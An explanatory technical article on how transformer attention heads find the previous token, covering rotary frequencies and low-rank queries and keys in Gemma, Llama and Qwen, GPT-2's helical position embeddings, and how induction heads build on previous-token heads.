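| 1 | 2 | 2.5 billion | 4.6 |
| 1, 0.1 and 0.01 | 6 | 270 | 4.6 |
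| 16 frequencies from 1 to 0.115 | 32 | 45 | 5.3 |

A logit of 45 is not far from what trained models produce, since the largest logit spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B was about 33. With the usual division by the square root of the head dimension, each of the 16 pairs needs a length of about 5.6. This is not unusually long, since Barbero and colleagues found lengths of up to about 10 in a Gemma 7B head that attends sharply to the current token. Rounding is not a problem at this size because bfloat16 numbers near 45 are only 0.25 apart.

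### Fast circles separate neighbours

For a slow circle with frequency w, the logit gap between the target and its neighbour is about Aw²/2, so a frequency ten times lower gives a gap a hundred times smaller. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, the gap is 5 × 10⁻⁹A. If a head of dimension 128 used all 64 of its frequencies with equal strength, the fastest 16 would supply 99% of this gap. Adding the other 48 would raise the largest logit from 45 to about 178 but make the head barely any sharper.

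*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between resolution and field. The resolution of a frequency w is the smallest distance d at which 1 − cos(wd) reaches a chosen threshold. Its field is π/w, the distance over which 1 − cos(wd) keeps increasing. The field is about 3 tokens for a frequency of 1 and about 314 for a frequency of 0.01.

They prove that if the useful information lies within W tokens, the best frequency among those whose field covers this range is π/W. For information one token back, π/W is about 3.14 radians per token. This is higher than any rotary frequency, so the fastest available one is best.

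To test the formula, Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on sequences of 4,096 noisy values. The underlying value stayed constant within each block, and the block length ranged from 32 to 2,048. The task was to retrieve the value 16 positions back. The average frequency in the second layer was roughly 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π divided by the block length. The models therefore adapted to how far information persisted in the data, even though the distance to the answer never changed.

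The trade-off also affects position interpolation, which divides every frequency by the same number so that a model can run on longer texts than it was trained on. Dividing by 2 makes a distance of two tokens produce the rotation that one token used to produce. A previous-token head with unchanged weights would then attend two tokens back, and at the fastest frequency the gap to neighbouring positions would fall from 0.46A to 0.12A.

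Wu and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a small retrieval model. On sequences of twice the training length, the model still attended at the distance it had learned. After interpolation by a factor of 2, its attention moved towards the middle of the longer sequence. They also tested interpolation on Meta's Llama-2-7B language model, using texts made of short arithmetic problems. The model could then answer some problems beyond its usual limit of 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy dropped across all lengths.

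### What a single head can and cannot do

Barbero and colleagues prove that a rotary head can learn a previous-token pattern, or a diagonal one in which each position attends to itself, to any sharpness over any fixed sequence length. For the diagonal pattern, the key equals the query. Even one frequency is enough in principle. Standard rotary frequencies never complete a whole number of turns in a whole number of tokens, so the target always has the highest logit, and longer query and key vectors widen the gap between it and every other logit. The theorem does not limit the length of these vectors, and for a single frequency it can be enormous, as the 710-token example shows.

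The same construction works for any distance. Barbero and colleagues use this to dispute a common explanation, which goes back to Su and colleagues, that RoPE is useful because it makes attention weaken with distance. This decay occurs when a query and key start out aligned, but if they start out misaligned, their dot product can increase with distance. A previous-token head depends on this increase, since its logit has to be higher one token back than at the current token. For queries and keys drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the average logit is zero at every distance.

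A head without any position encoding cannot learn to attend sharply to either the current token or the previous one. The proof uses a text of three tokens, a start marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies of the word have identical vectors and therefore identical keys, so the head at the third position must give them equal weight. The start marker also receives some weight, which leaves each copy with less than half. This happens at any head dimension and with logits of any size, so low rank is not the cause.

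Barbero and colleagues limit this result to a head in isolation. It applies directly to the first layer, where the head's only input is the token vectors. In later layers, the two copies may no longer be identical, because the causal mask lets earlier heads treat them differently. Barbero and colleagues cite an earlier proof that several layers can in principle recover positions this way.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

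Barbero and colleagues then looked for these patterns in Gemma 7B, whose heads have dimension 256 and so 128 rotary frequencies. They measured the average length of each coordinate pair in the queries and keys on ten Shakespeare quotations. A pair's length limits how much its frequency can contribute to the logits. In every layer, the longest pairs were mostly at low frequencies, and high frequencies were noticeably used mainly in the first and last layers.

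Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of high frequencies. Head 5 is a diagonal head and head 8 is a previous-token head. Other positional heads showed the same heavy use of high frequencies, including a diagonal head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Barbero and colleagues could not explain the purpose of a diagonal head, since it largely repeats what the residual stream already does. They suggested that it might be a flaw of training.

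To see how closely the heads followed their construction, they compared each logit with the highest value possible for the lengths of its query and key. A logit reaches this limit only if the two rotated vectors point in the same direction. In head 5, the logits for tokens 2 to 7 attending to themselves were between 70% and 81% of the limit. In a diagonal head near the end of the model, one token's logit reached 91%.

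The previous-token head matched less closely. Its seven logits on the previous token ranged from 18% of the limit (18.91 out of 102.41) to 45% (35.31 out of 79.13). Barbero and colleagues expected a larger difference for this head because it has to learn a separate rotation for each frequency, but they still call the learned solution strikingly similar to their own.

The logits on the current token suggest that head 8 differs from the exact construction in a more basic way. In the construction, they would be at least 54% as high as those on the previous token, because no rotary frequency exceeds 1 radian per token and the cosine of 1 is 0.54. In head 8, they were at most 24% as high, and one was negative, which is impossible in the construction. The head therefore separates the two positions better than the construction would with the same peak logits. The gap between the two logits ranged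 from 10.6 to 30.1, and even the smallest gap gives the current token less than 0.003% as much weight as the previous one.

One possible explanation is that some low-frequency pairs lower all the logits in a row by about the same amount. This would keep the logits well below their limit without changing the attention weights. The published logits are not enough to test this because they are totals over all frequencies. They also cover only the first few tokens of a text.

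### Are low frequencies for content?

Barbero and colleagues propose that heads use high frequencies to identify positions and low frequencies to carry information about content, since low-frequency pairs barely turn over short distances. One Gemma 7B head appears to use both. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. It uses high frequencies to detect that the apostrophe is one token back. A pair that turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or about a quarter of a turn over Gemma's context of about 8,000 tokens, raises the start marker's logit and lowers those of other tokens.

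Even a slow pair eventually turns far enough to disrupt a content-based match. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary frequency cannot keep its attention on a chosen token in arbitrarily long texts, although *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* points out that the proof covers only one frequency. When Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B models from scratch, leaving the slowest quarter of the frequencies unrotated slightly improved predictions.

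Wu and colleagues argue that low frequencies also encode position, because a slow pair still changes the logit with distance, only more gradually. In their experiments, the range of dependencies in the training data determined which frequencies a model used. They also found that the frequencies in Qwen2.5-1.5B contributed almost equally before training and that low ones dominated afterwards, with a similar distribution on general instructions and mathematics problems. Their account and that of Barbero and colleagues both predict that a previous-token head will rely on high frequencies, but they differ on slow pairs, which Wu and colleagues say can also encode long distances.

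## How low is the rank inside the rotary heads of trained language models?

In the exact rotary construction, all tokens share one query and one key, so the queries and keys each have rank one. Trained heads that attend at a fixed distance come close to this. Cheng and colleagues found that in these heads, a single direction usually holds over 90% of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. However, few of these heads have near-permutation patterns, and most of the sharpest attend to the current token, not the previous one.

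### Finding heads that attend at a fixed distance

A head's slash score is its average attention weight at a fixed offset. Cheng and colleagues computed these scores for Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts from LongBenchV2, a benchmark of long documents, with each prompt cut to 6,000 tokens. They called a head slash-dominant if it scored at least 0.1 at an offset from 0 to 4. They skipped offsets 5 to 499 because they considered attention there too dependent on meaning.

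By this standard, 39 heads in Gemma, 50 in Llama and 86 in Qwen attend to the previous token. The table shows the three highest-scoring heads in each model. L21H15 means head 15 in layer 21, counting both from zero. The last two columns give the share of squared size in the top singular direction, with the effective rank at 95% in brackets.

| Head | Score on documents | Score on random tokens | Queries | Keys |
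|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 (2) | 0.942 (2) |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 (20) | 0.896 (18) |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 (16) | 0.914 (8) |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 (1) | 0.860 (6) |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 (1) | 0.788 (23) |
| Llama L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 (1) | 0.838 (19) |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 (1) | 0.712 (33) |
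| Qwen L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.952 (1) | 0.699 (32) |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 (3) | 0.999 (1) |

Only Gemma's L0H7 comes close to a one-step shift on real documents. It is probably the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues, counting from one, called head 8. None of the other 174 heads reaches a score of 0.7. A middling score such as 0.5 is ambiguous, because the head may split its weight in every row or attend sharply in half of them.

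Heads that attend to the current token are sharper. At least three in Gemma and two in Qwen score 1.000 to three decimal places, and the best one in Llama scores 0.961.

To find out whether the patterns depend on meaning, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on 500 prompts of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Most slash-dominant heads kept more than half their score, and eight of the nine heads in the table scored higher than before. One possible explanation is that real text contains tokens that draw attention away from the previous one, but they did not test this.

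They conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. The test shows that the pattern does not require meaningful text, but the model still has to learn it. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, followed two Pythia models through training using their public checkpoints. In each model, the head that became the main previous-token head started with a score of about 0.01 and reached 0.37 after 512 training steps and 0.95 after 1,000.

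### Nearly constant queries and keys

For each head, Cheng and colleagues put the queries and keys before rotation into separate matrices, with one row per token. They did not subtract the average row, so a large vector common to all tokens shows up as one strong direction. In each model, the top direction's share, averaged over the slash-dominant heads, exceeded 0.9 for the queries or the keys. Over all heads, the shares were lower and the effective ranks much higher. The lengths of the vectors also varied little in the slash-dominant heads, by at most 12% of their average.

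The low rank appears only when the query and key weights multiply the residual stream. For the nine heads in the table, the residual stream itself has an effective rank of 160 to 408. The query and key weights have an effective rank of 122 to 221 out of 256 in Gemma, and 61 to 109 out of 128 in the other two models.

In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, the queries are nearly constant, but the keys still vary from token to token. L21H15's queries have an effective rank of 1, while its keys have an effective rank of 33 and 29% of their squared size lies outside the top direction. A token whose key matches the common query well can therefore compete with the previous token for attention.

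Cheng and colleagues also deleted directions that seemed unimportant. They ranked the singular directions of each head's query and key weights by how much of the actual queries or keys they carried. In Qwen, they kept enough directions to retain 92% of the squared size of the queries or keys, and compressed only the matrices that needed no more than about 32 directions. This removed 6.5% of all query and key parameters. The average score on the LongBench benchmark barely changed, from 37.80 to 37.84, but the score on coding tasks fell from 63.65 to 57.13. A similar compression of Llama removed 5.9% of these parameters and lowered its coding score from 49.27 to 35.99.

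Heads without a slash pattern can also have nearly constant queries and keys. *TriAttention* (2026) uses this property to save memory during long reasoning tasks. It measures how closely vectors share a direction by dividing the length of their average by their average length. The result is 1 if they all point the same way and near 0 if they point in all directions equally. In Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the 1,152 heads scored above 0.95 on mathematics, coding and chat. For vectors of equal length, a score of 0.95 means that one direction accounts for at least 90% of their total squared length. The analysis focuses on the frequencies that contribute most to each head's logits, which may explain why Cheng and colleagues found higher ranks in ordinary heads.

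*TriAttention* also predicts each head's logits from its average query and average key alone. At distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the correlation between predicted and actual logits averaged more than 0.5 across the heads of three models, based on Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama3. The predicted logits peak at nearby tokens in some heads and at distant tokens in others, so nearly constant queries and keys are not enough to make a previous-token head.

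### Where the shared direction comes from

Cheng and colleagues traced the shared direction in the first layer to the token embeddings, which are all the residual stream contains at that point. In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with its axis. A head whose weights pick out this axis produces nearly the same query or key for every token.

In each head, one singular direction of the weights contributes most to the queries, and one contributes most to the keys. How far embeddings extend along these directions varies much less across the vocabulary than how far they extend along a random direction. For Gemma's L0H7, the standard deviation was 6.9% of the average for the queries and 6.2% for the keys. For Llama's L0H2, the figures were 20.1% and 24.8%. Along a random direction, the standard deviation was 953% of the average in Gemma and 1,312%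 in Llama.

The embeddings themselves still differ considerably. In Gemma, no single direction accounts for more than 34% of their total squared length, so if their lengths are similar, a typical embedding is at least 54 degrees from any given direction.

A simplified example shows how a head can turn such varied embeddings into nearly constant queries. Suppose that a third of each embedding's squared length lies along the axis and the rest is spread evenly over 3,000 other directions. A head that reads the axis and 255 of the other directions with equal strength picks up all of the axis component but only 8.5% of the rest, so the axis accounts for 85% of the queries' squared length. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so the head's weights probably also have to favour the axis or avoid the directions in which tokens differ most.

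Qwen2.5 gets its shared direction mainly from its query and key biases. In L0H6, the token-dependent part of the query has an average length of 6.4, and the bias has a length of 13.5. For the keys, the lengths are 7.1 and 467. The bias is longer for both queries and keys in all seven first-layer heads that Cheng and colleagues list. One sentence in their paper says the opposite, but their measurements support their conclusion that the biases dominate. The key bias affects attention only because RoPE rotates it.

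Content can still matter when the share is close to 1. In L0H6, the top direction holds 99.9% of the keys' squared size, but the token-dependent part of a key can still raise or lower a logit by up to about 9, which could be enough to override a preference for the previous token. This estimate assumes that the query's two parts are perpendicular, which gives the query a length of about 15.

This account covers only the first layer. Six of the nine heads in the table are in later layers, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain how the residual stream there provides a shared direction.

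### Removing frequencies

When queries and keys are nearly constant, each rotary frequency contributes a cosine of the distance between tokens to the logit. To see which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues divided the 64 frequencies of a head into fast, medium and slow groups, and stopped the rotation for six frequencies in one group at a time. An unrotated pair of coordinates adds almost the same amount to every logit in a row of the attention matrix, so it has little effect on the softmax. The table gives the slash scores at offset 1.

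| Head | Original | Without six fast | Without six medium | Without six slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Gemma L13H3 | 0.333 | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Llama L1H20 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.331 | 0.341 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |
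| Qwen L13H13 | 0.664 | 0.108 | 0.629 | 0.654 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |

In seven of the nine heads, removing six fast frequencies eliminates most of the pattern, while removing six medium or slow ones has little effect. The cosine formula predicts this, since only fast frequencies separate neighbouring positions well. The other two heads, L19H13 and L13H3, lose the same amount of the pattern whichever group is removed. This suggests that the original and modified runs differ in some other way, so the scores for these two heads are weak evidence about frequencies.

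Each frequency's contribution to an attention logit has a cosine part, which is the same for equal distances forwards and backwards, and a sine part, which has opposite signs in the two directions. In a different test of the rotary mechanism, Li removed the sine part from one head at a time and measured the model's loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence, which induction heads help to predict. Removing it from L14H26 in Llama-3-8B raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.91, more than for any other head in the model. Removing it from most other strong previous-token heads had almost no effect, possibly because the model has several heads that can do the same job.

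A model can also learn to form previous-token heads without the sine part. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that reduced the sine part to zero, and the heads still developed, though they took about 1.4 times as long. A sum of cosines can peak at both the previous and the next token, and the causal mask removes the next one.

### The pulse condition and the training theorem

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head if the rotary frequencies satisfy a certain condition. For every distance x up to the text length N, the sum

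cos(w₁x) + cos(w₂x) + …

must be close to a pulse, which has the value C₁ + C₂ at x = 0 and C₂ at every other distance. The permitted error is a constant times C₁/N. For example, frequencies of one, two and three sevenths of a turn per token give a sum of 3 at distance zero and exactly −0.5 at distances 1 to 6. The head can then move the pulse to offset 1 by rotating its query relative to its key.

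Cheng and colleagues say that all three language models satisfy the condition. They support this with plots of this sum for the active frequencies, those whose contribution exceeds a tenth of the largest. The plots have a tall peak at zero, but standard rotary frequencies cannot closely match a pulse. One step from the peak, the sum is still at least 54% of the peak height, as in the exact construction, and at longer distances it falls to about zero or below. Any constant therefore differs from the sum by at least 27% of the peak height at one of these distances, while the condition permits less error as the text gets longer. Trained heads have more freedom than the condition allows, because they can give each frequency its own strength and phase.

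The theorem concerns a two-layer model with one head per layer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt alternates inputs with their labels and ends with an input whose label the model must predict. Every embedding contains the same constant vector, stored separately from the content, and the first head's queries and keys can read only that vector. Training adjusts only the query weights, first in one layer and then in the other.

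The first head learns to give at least 1 − ε of its attention to the previous position, where ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. This links each label to the input before it. The second head then learns to attend to labels whose inputs match the final input. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find a sharp shift when queries and keys have rank one, but not why a language model would develop such queries and keys, since the first head in the theorem can use only those.

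### Faint lines at long distances

Cheng and colleagues also searched offsets from 500 to 5,000, using a threshold of 0.001, which is five times the weight that uniform attention would give each of 5,000 positions. They found heads above this threshold in Llama and Qwen but not in Gemma. The highest score they list is 0.0075, for Qwen's L6H2 at an offset of 2,294, so more than 99% of that head's attention goes elsewhere. The queries or keys of these heads are again close to rank one, but their attention patterns are far from shifts by those offsets.

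Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WavePrune* that some of these lines are false peaks like those described earlier, repeating a line near the diagonal. They prove that, for any set of frequencies, if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many distances have logits arbitrarily close to the highest. There are infinitely many positions but only finitely many distinguishable combinations of angles at any given precision, so some combination must recur infinitely often. Du and colleagues acknowledge that with many frequencies, the repeats guaranteed by this proof may be too far away to matter in practice.

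The offsets that Cheng and colleagues report fit this explanation. Qwen's L1H15, a previous-token head, has faint lines at offsets of 516, 523, 554 and 2,294. The fastest circle makes a full turn every 6.28 tokens, and adding 82, 83, 88 and 365 turns to an offset of 1 gives 516.2, 522.5, 553.9 and 2,294.4. Two previous-token heads in Llama's second layer have a line at 3,827, and adding 609 turns to an offset of 1 gives 3,827.5.

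Du and colleagues remove the repeats by ignoring each frequency's contribution beyond its first full turn. This eliminated the extra lines in a previous-token head of Qwen3-8B. It also raised scores on HELMET, a benchmark for long texts, in four of five models without retraining, from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B, for example. In the fifth, Llama3.1-8B, the score fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The method changes the logits of every head, so we can't tell from these scores how much the repeats themselves matter.

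A smaller experiment tests their effect on sharpness more directly. Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models on number sequences in which each term depends only on the previous four. When they doubled the sequence length from 2,048 to 4,096, attention on nearby tokens fell to 76.7% of its previous level in the standard model and to 82.8% in the model without repeats.

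## How do GPT-2's heads find the previous token with learned positions?

GPT-2 learns a vector for each of its 1,024 positions, rather than using fixed sinusoids or rotation, and adds it to the token's vector once, before the first layer. The early heads of GPT-2 small seem to find the previous token by giving higher scores to later positions and lowering the score of the current token. Since the causal mask removes future tokens, the previous token is left with the highest score. A head could instead turn each position vector back by one step, as in the sinusoidal construction, but these heads don't seem to. A later head, L4H11, uses the early heads' rough shift to produce a much sharper one.

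### Positions on a helix

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that three dimensions capture about 91% of the variance in the position vectors, and that the positions lie in order along a helix in those three dimensions.

The first and last positions lie off the curve. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suspect that the last position is undertrained because GPT-2 never has to predict a 1,025th token.

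The learned position embeddings form a clear helix in eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted, though nothing in GPT-2's design imposes one. Farrell also found a helix in a two-layer model, and suggests in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* that this shape lets a head shift every position with a similar transformation, as sinusoidal embeddings do.

The position vectors also stay mostly separate from token content. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports that no token vector has a cosine similarity above 0.15 with a position vector, and that the position vectors vary only moderately in length after the first 100. GPT-2 normalises the sum of the token and position vectors before attention, so if the position vectors varied a lot in length, the same token's content would be stronger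 at some positions than at others.

### A slope separates neighbours better than a peak

As on the single slow circle, a query that points at the target's position vector barely separates the target from its neighbours, because the logit varies smoothly with position and is almost flat near its peak. On a circle of 1,024 positions with a squared radius of 1,000, the target's logit is only 0.019 higher than its neighbours'.

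In a follow-up post in August 2023, Yedidia argued that L2H2 and other early heads instead use the tangent to the helix, which is its direction at the current position. In the sinusoidal construction, this means rotating the query by a quarter turn instead of one step. On the same circle, each nearby position then scores about 6.1 higher than the one before it, a gap 326 times as large as with the one-step rotation. The larger gaps also make the head more robust to token content and other information that leaks into the directions that encode position.

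The tangent gives higher scores to positions further along the helix, including future positions, which the causal mask removes. On a circle, positions more than half a turn back would also score higher than the current one. A helix can avoid this if the query also has a component along the helix's axis, because position keeps increasing in that direction.

Kamoda and colleagues found a similar combination in GPT-2's first layer by splitting its attention logits into terms for position and token content. One term comes from the query bias and rises steadily with the key's position. Another, the product of two position vectors, oscillates but also favours nearby tokens. For L0H7, the sum of these terms predicts attention concentrated on the last few tokens, and Kamoda and colleagues saw a similar pattern on web text. However, the first term has a fixed direction, whereas Yedidia's tangent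 turns with position. The analysis also does not cover L2H2 and L3H3, which are in later layers.

### Removing the current token

A slope alone would make each position attend mostly to itself. In Yedidia's plots of L2H2's logits, the scores of nearby tokens rise towards the current token but drop sharply at the current token itself. Yedidia attributes the drop to a negative match, in which the head lowers the score of any token whose content matches the current one.

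The next table shows how this works on the text A B C C D. The logit for position j is 2j, minus 6 if its token matches the current token.

| Query position | Token | Logits left by the mask | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2, −2 | 0.982, 0.018 |
| 3 | C | 2, 4, 0 | 0.117, 0.867, 0.016 |
| 4 | C | 2, 4, 0, 2 | 0.105, 0.776, 0.014, 0.105 |
| 5 | D | 2, 4, 6, 8, 4 | 0.002, 0.016, 0.115, 0.851, 0.016 |

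The method fails at position 4 because both copies of C incur the penalty, so the head attends to B instead of the previous token. Unlike the heads in Barbero and colleagues' proof about repeated tokens, this head has position information, but the penalty outweighs it. Yedidia saw the same weakness in GPT-2, including in L4H11, whose attention pattern is disturbed where a token immediately repeats.

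If the penalty removes the current token completely, a slope of s per position leaves 1 − e⁻ˢ of the weight on the previous token in a long text. A slope of 1.1 gives the previous token twice as much weight as all the others combined, and a slope of 4.6 gives it about 100 times as much.

Yedidia reports roughly these ratios for L3H3 and L4H11. However, the ranking behind them compares each attention pattern's strongest diagonal only with its second strongest, so the ratios may overstate the previous token's lead over everything else combined. In 69 of the 144 heads, the strongest diagonal is the one just before the main diagonal, which makes them previous-token heads by a much looser standard.

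### The early heads do not depend on the original helix

Yedidia tested the role of the learned position vectors by replacing each group of 10 neighbouring vectors with their average. GPT-2 still copied the right word from its prompt with more than 99% confidence. The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed. Performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 or 100.

The heads must therefore have another source of precise position information. To find it, Yedidia gave GPT-2 a text that repeated one token 1,024 times and subtracted the average residual vector at each layer. The remainders, which Yedidia calls extended positional embeddings, depend only on position. At layer 2, counting from zero, they form a different helix from the original, although the three main dimensions of the two helices are within about 10 degrees of each other.

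Yedidia attributes the new helix to early heads that attend roughly evenly to all previous tokens. The averaging would have little effect on such heads. Suppose, for example, that the position vector is just the position number, and a head writes the average of all the numbers so far. At position 500 it writes 250.5, and this rises by 0.5 with each further token. If positions 501 to 510 all share the number 505.5, its output still rises by about 0.5 per token, because each new token raises the average.

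Later work supports the idea that GPT-2 rewrites its position information, but points to other ways of doing so. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied five heads, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, whose output depends strongly on position. Three attend mainly to the start marker, whose value vector is always the same, but the amount of attention on it varies. In L1H3, the position vector predicts this amount almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the head writes a fixed vector in an amount that depends on position.

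Each head's position-dependent output is nearly two-dimensional, and at most 19% of its variance lies in the directions that the original position vectors use. Adler and colleagues removed the 20 dimensions that hold most of this output from the five heads. GPT-2's loss rose by 0.0117, compared with 0.0003 when they removed the same dimensions from other layer-1 heads. The attention patterns that changed most were in layer 2, which contains L2H2 and L2H4. Adler and colleagues did not test whether previous-token attention in particular depends on this position-dependent output.

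Adler and colleagues' finding of new directions may seem to conflict with Yedidia's angles of about 10 degrees. Yedidia used repeated tokens and measured the whole residual stream, which still contains the original position vectors. Adler and colleagues isolated what five heads add on ordinary text, over positions 8 to 191. But they found that each head's addition is about as large as the original code or larger, so the difference in method may not fully explain the apparent conflict.

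The first layer's feed-forward network, which transforms each residual vector separately, also rewrites positions. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) swapped the parts of the network's output at positions 1 and 2 that lie along its transformed position vectors. Average attention to the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.035, but only to 0.557 when they swapped the parts along the original position vectors. This shows that later layers can depend on a transformed position code, although the experiment studied the attention sink rather than previous-token heads.

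*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) reports related evidence from heads that copy letters into an acronym. Swapping the position vectors of two words barely changed where these heads attended, but swapping earlier heads' attention values affected GPT-2's performance.

The order of the layers also fits Yedidia's account. In *Positional kernels of attention heads*, Gibson estimated each head's positional preference by averaging its keys at each position over about 500 texts. Layer 1 has many heads that attend broadly, while heads with a strong preference for nearby tokens are most common in layers 2 and 3.

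### How L4H11 sharpens the shift

In L4H11, the logit for the previous token stands out above the rest, and the logits don't drop at the current token as they do in the early heads.

Yedidia concludes that L4H11 combines information from at least six earlier heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. All six have the drop at the current token. The post does not specify how L4H11 uses their outputs to identify the previous token. It may use Q-composition, in which case the earlier heads would copy some of the previous token's content to the current position, and L4H11 would use this copy as its query to find the position with matching content. Earlier occurrences of the same token would also match, so the head would still need rough position information to choose the latest one.

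To test whether L4H11 depends on earlier attention, Yedidia prevented every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, even though the learned position vectors were left intact. The intervention blocks all the information that heads in those layers would have carried from the previous token, so it does not show which information L4H11 depends on.

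A second test shows a clearer difference between the early heads and L4H11. Averaging the extended positional embeddings in groups of 10 just before L2H2 severely damaged its pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 had little effect. L4H11 apparently needs only a rough position by that stage, because earlier heads have already supplied information about the previous token. Yedidia plotted these results for short passages and gave no averages over many texts, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

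Yedidia also edited L4H11's attention to see whether it affects copying. In one prompt, GPT-2 gave "turtle" a 99% probability as the next word because that word had followed "ninja" earlier. Yedidia redirected L4H11 so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja" instead, and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. Without the doubling, the edit made little difference, possibly because later heads also use the output of the other previous-token heads.

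### The slope needs fewer dimensions than the match

Yedidia did not measure the rank of these heads, but the account implies that the negative match uses most of it. A slope along a fixed direction has rank one because it adds the same amount to every logit in a column. A tangent that turns with the helix needs two dimensions, or three if the query also uses the axis.

The match is harder because it has to lower the current token's score without lowering the previous token's, whichever tokens they are. Giving each distinct token its own axis would take four dimensions in the A B C C D example, but 50,257 for GPT-2's full vocabulary. GPT-2's heads have only 64 dimensions, so different tokens must share directions and will sometimes partly match.

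Position vectors cannot easily replace token content in this match because they change so little from one position to the next. A penalty for being near the current position would lower the previous token's attention score almost as much as the current token's.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how many dimensions position takes up in the residual stream. They averaged the residual vectors at each position over 6,400 texts and subtracted the overall average. In GPT-2, the resulting vectors follow a smooth, often spiral curve at nearly every layer. The estimated rank of these vectors ranges from 9 to 15, but their stable rank is about 2 in most layers, so a few directions dominate.

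Song and Zhong also examined the query-key matrices and found that many heads have a low-rank part, concentrated in about 20 directions associated with position, and a diagonal part that acts on token content. A diagonal part with negative entries could lower the score of matching tokens, as Yedidia's account requires, but Song and Zhong do not report whether L2H2 or L3H3 has one. It could only be approximate, because subtracting a full match over all 768 coordinates would take a rank of 768, which is higher than the rank of a single head's query-key matrix.

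Another of Song and Zhong's measurements suggests why GPT-2 needs the negative match. When they calculated logits from the positional averages alone, more than 43% of GPT-2's heads gave the current position the highest score among the visible positions in over 80% of rows. Because the scores change smoothly, nearby positions also score highly, which they offer as an explanation for local attention. But without something to suppress the current token, such a head would mostly attend to it.

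A much simpler task can be solved with one direction and no match. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu trained a small attention model with two-dimensional vectors to copy the third token of a four-token text. The third position's vector moved to the opposite side of zero from the other three. The query-key matrix gave higher scores to vectors on opposite sides, so the last position attended mostly to the third. This works because only one position has to make a prediction, whereas a previous-token head has to choose a different target in every row.

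### A smaller model that points directly

Models can also learn solutions other than negative matching. In *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, Farrell describes L0H3, a previous-token head in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. L0H3 is in the first layer, so it cannot use information from earlier heads.

Farrell ran the model on random tokens, once with position vectors alone, once with token vectors alone and once with both. At position 8, counting from zero, the position-only logits peak at position 7, and the logits for positions 6 and 8 are lower and about equal. This pattern is a peak at the target, as in the sinusoidal construction, rather than a slope with the current token removed. After softmax, position 7 gets nearly all the weight.

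The peak is weaker when token vectors are included. The start marker and position 7 share most of the weight, while positions 6 and 8 receive about 0.07 each. Normalisation may contribute, because adding a token vector reduces the position vector's share of the total. Farrell also found that this model's position vectors are longest near the start of the text, so the peak could be less sharp at later positions.

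With position vectors alone, the head also cannot attend from position 1 back to position 0. Farrell also tested texts in which a token A was followed by B and then appeared again. When the first A was at position 1, after the start marker, the model gave B an average probability of 0.055 after the second A. When the text began with A instead, that probability fell to 0.0000072. Farrell suggests that the model depends on the start marker because its training texts included one, and does not attribute the drop to L0H3 alone.

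Another head in the same layer attends two tokens back, but much less sharply. With position vectors alone, it gives 0.59 of its weight to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three back. With token vectors included, it computes something like a weighted average of the last five tokens.

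## How does an induction head use the previous-token head's output?

In the text A B … A, an induction head has to attend from the second A to B, but B's own token vector doesn't show that B follows an A. The previous-token head adds this information by copying the first A into B's residual vector. The induction head then compares the current token with the copy stored at each earlier position, instead of with the token at that position. This is called K-composition because an earlier head's output helps form a later head's keys.

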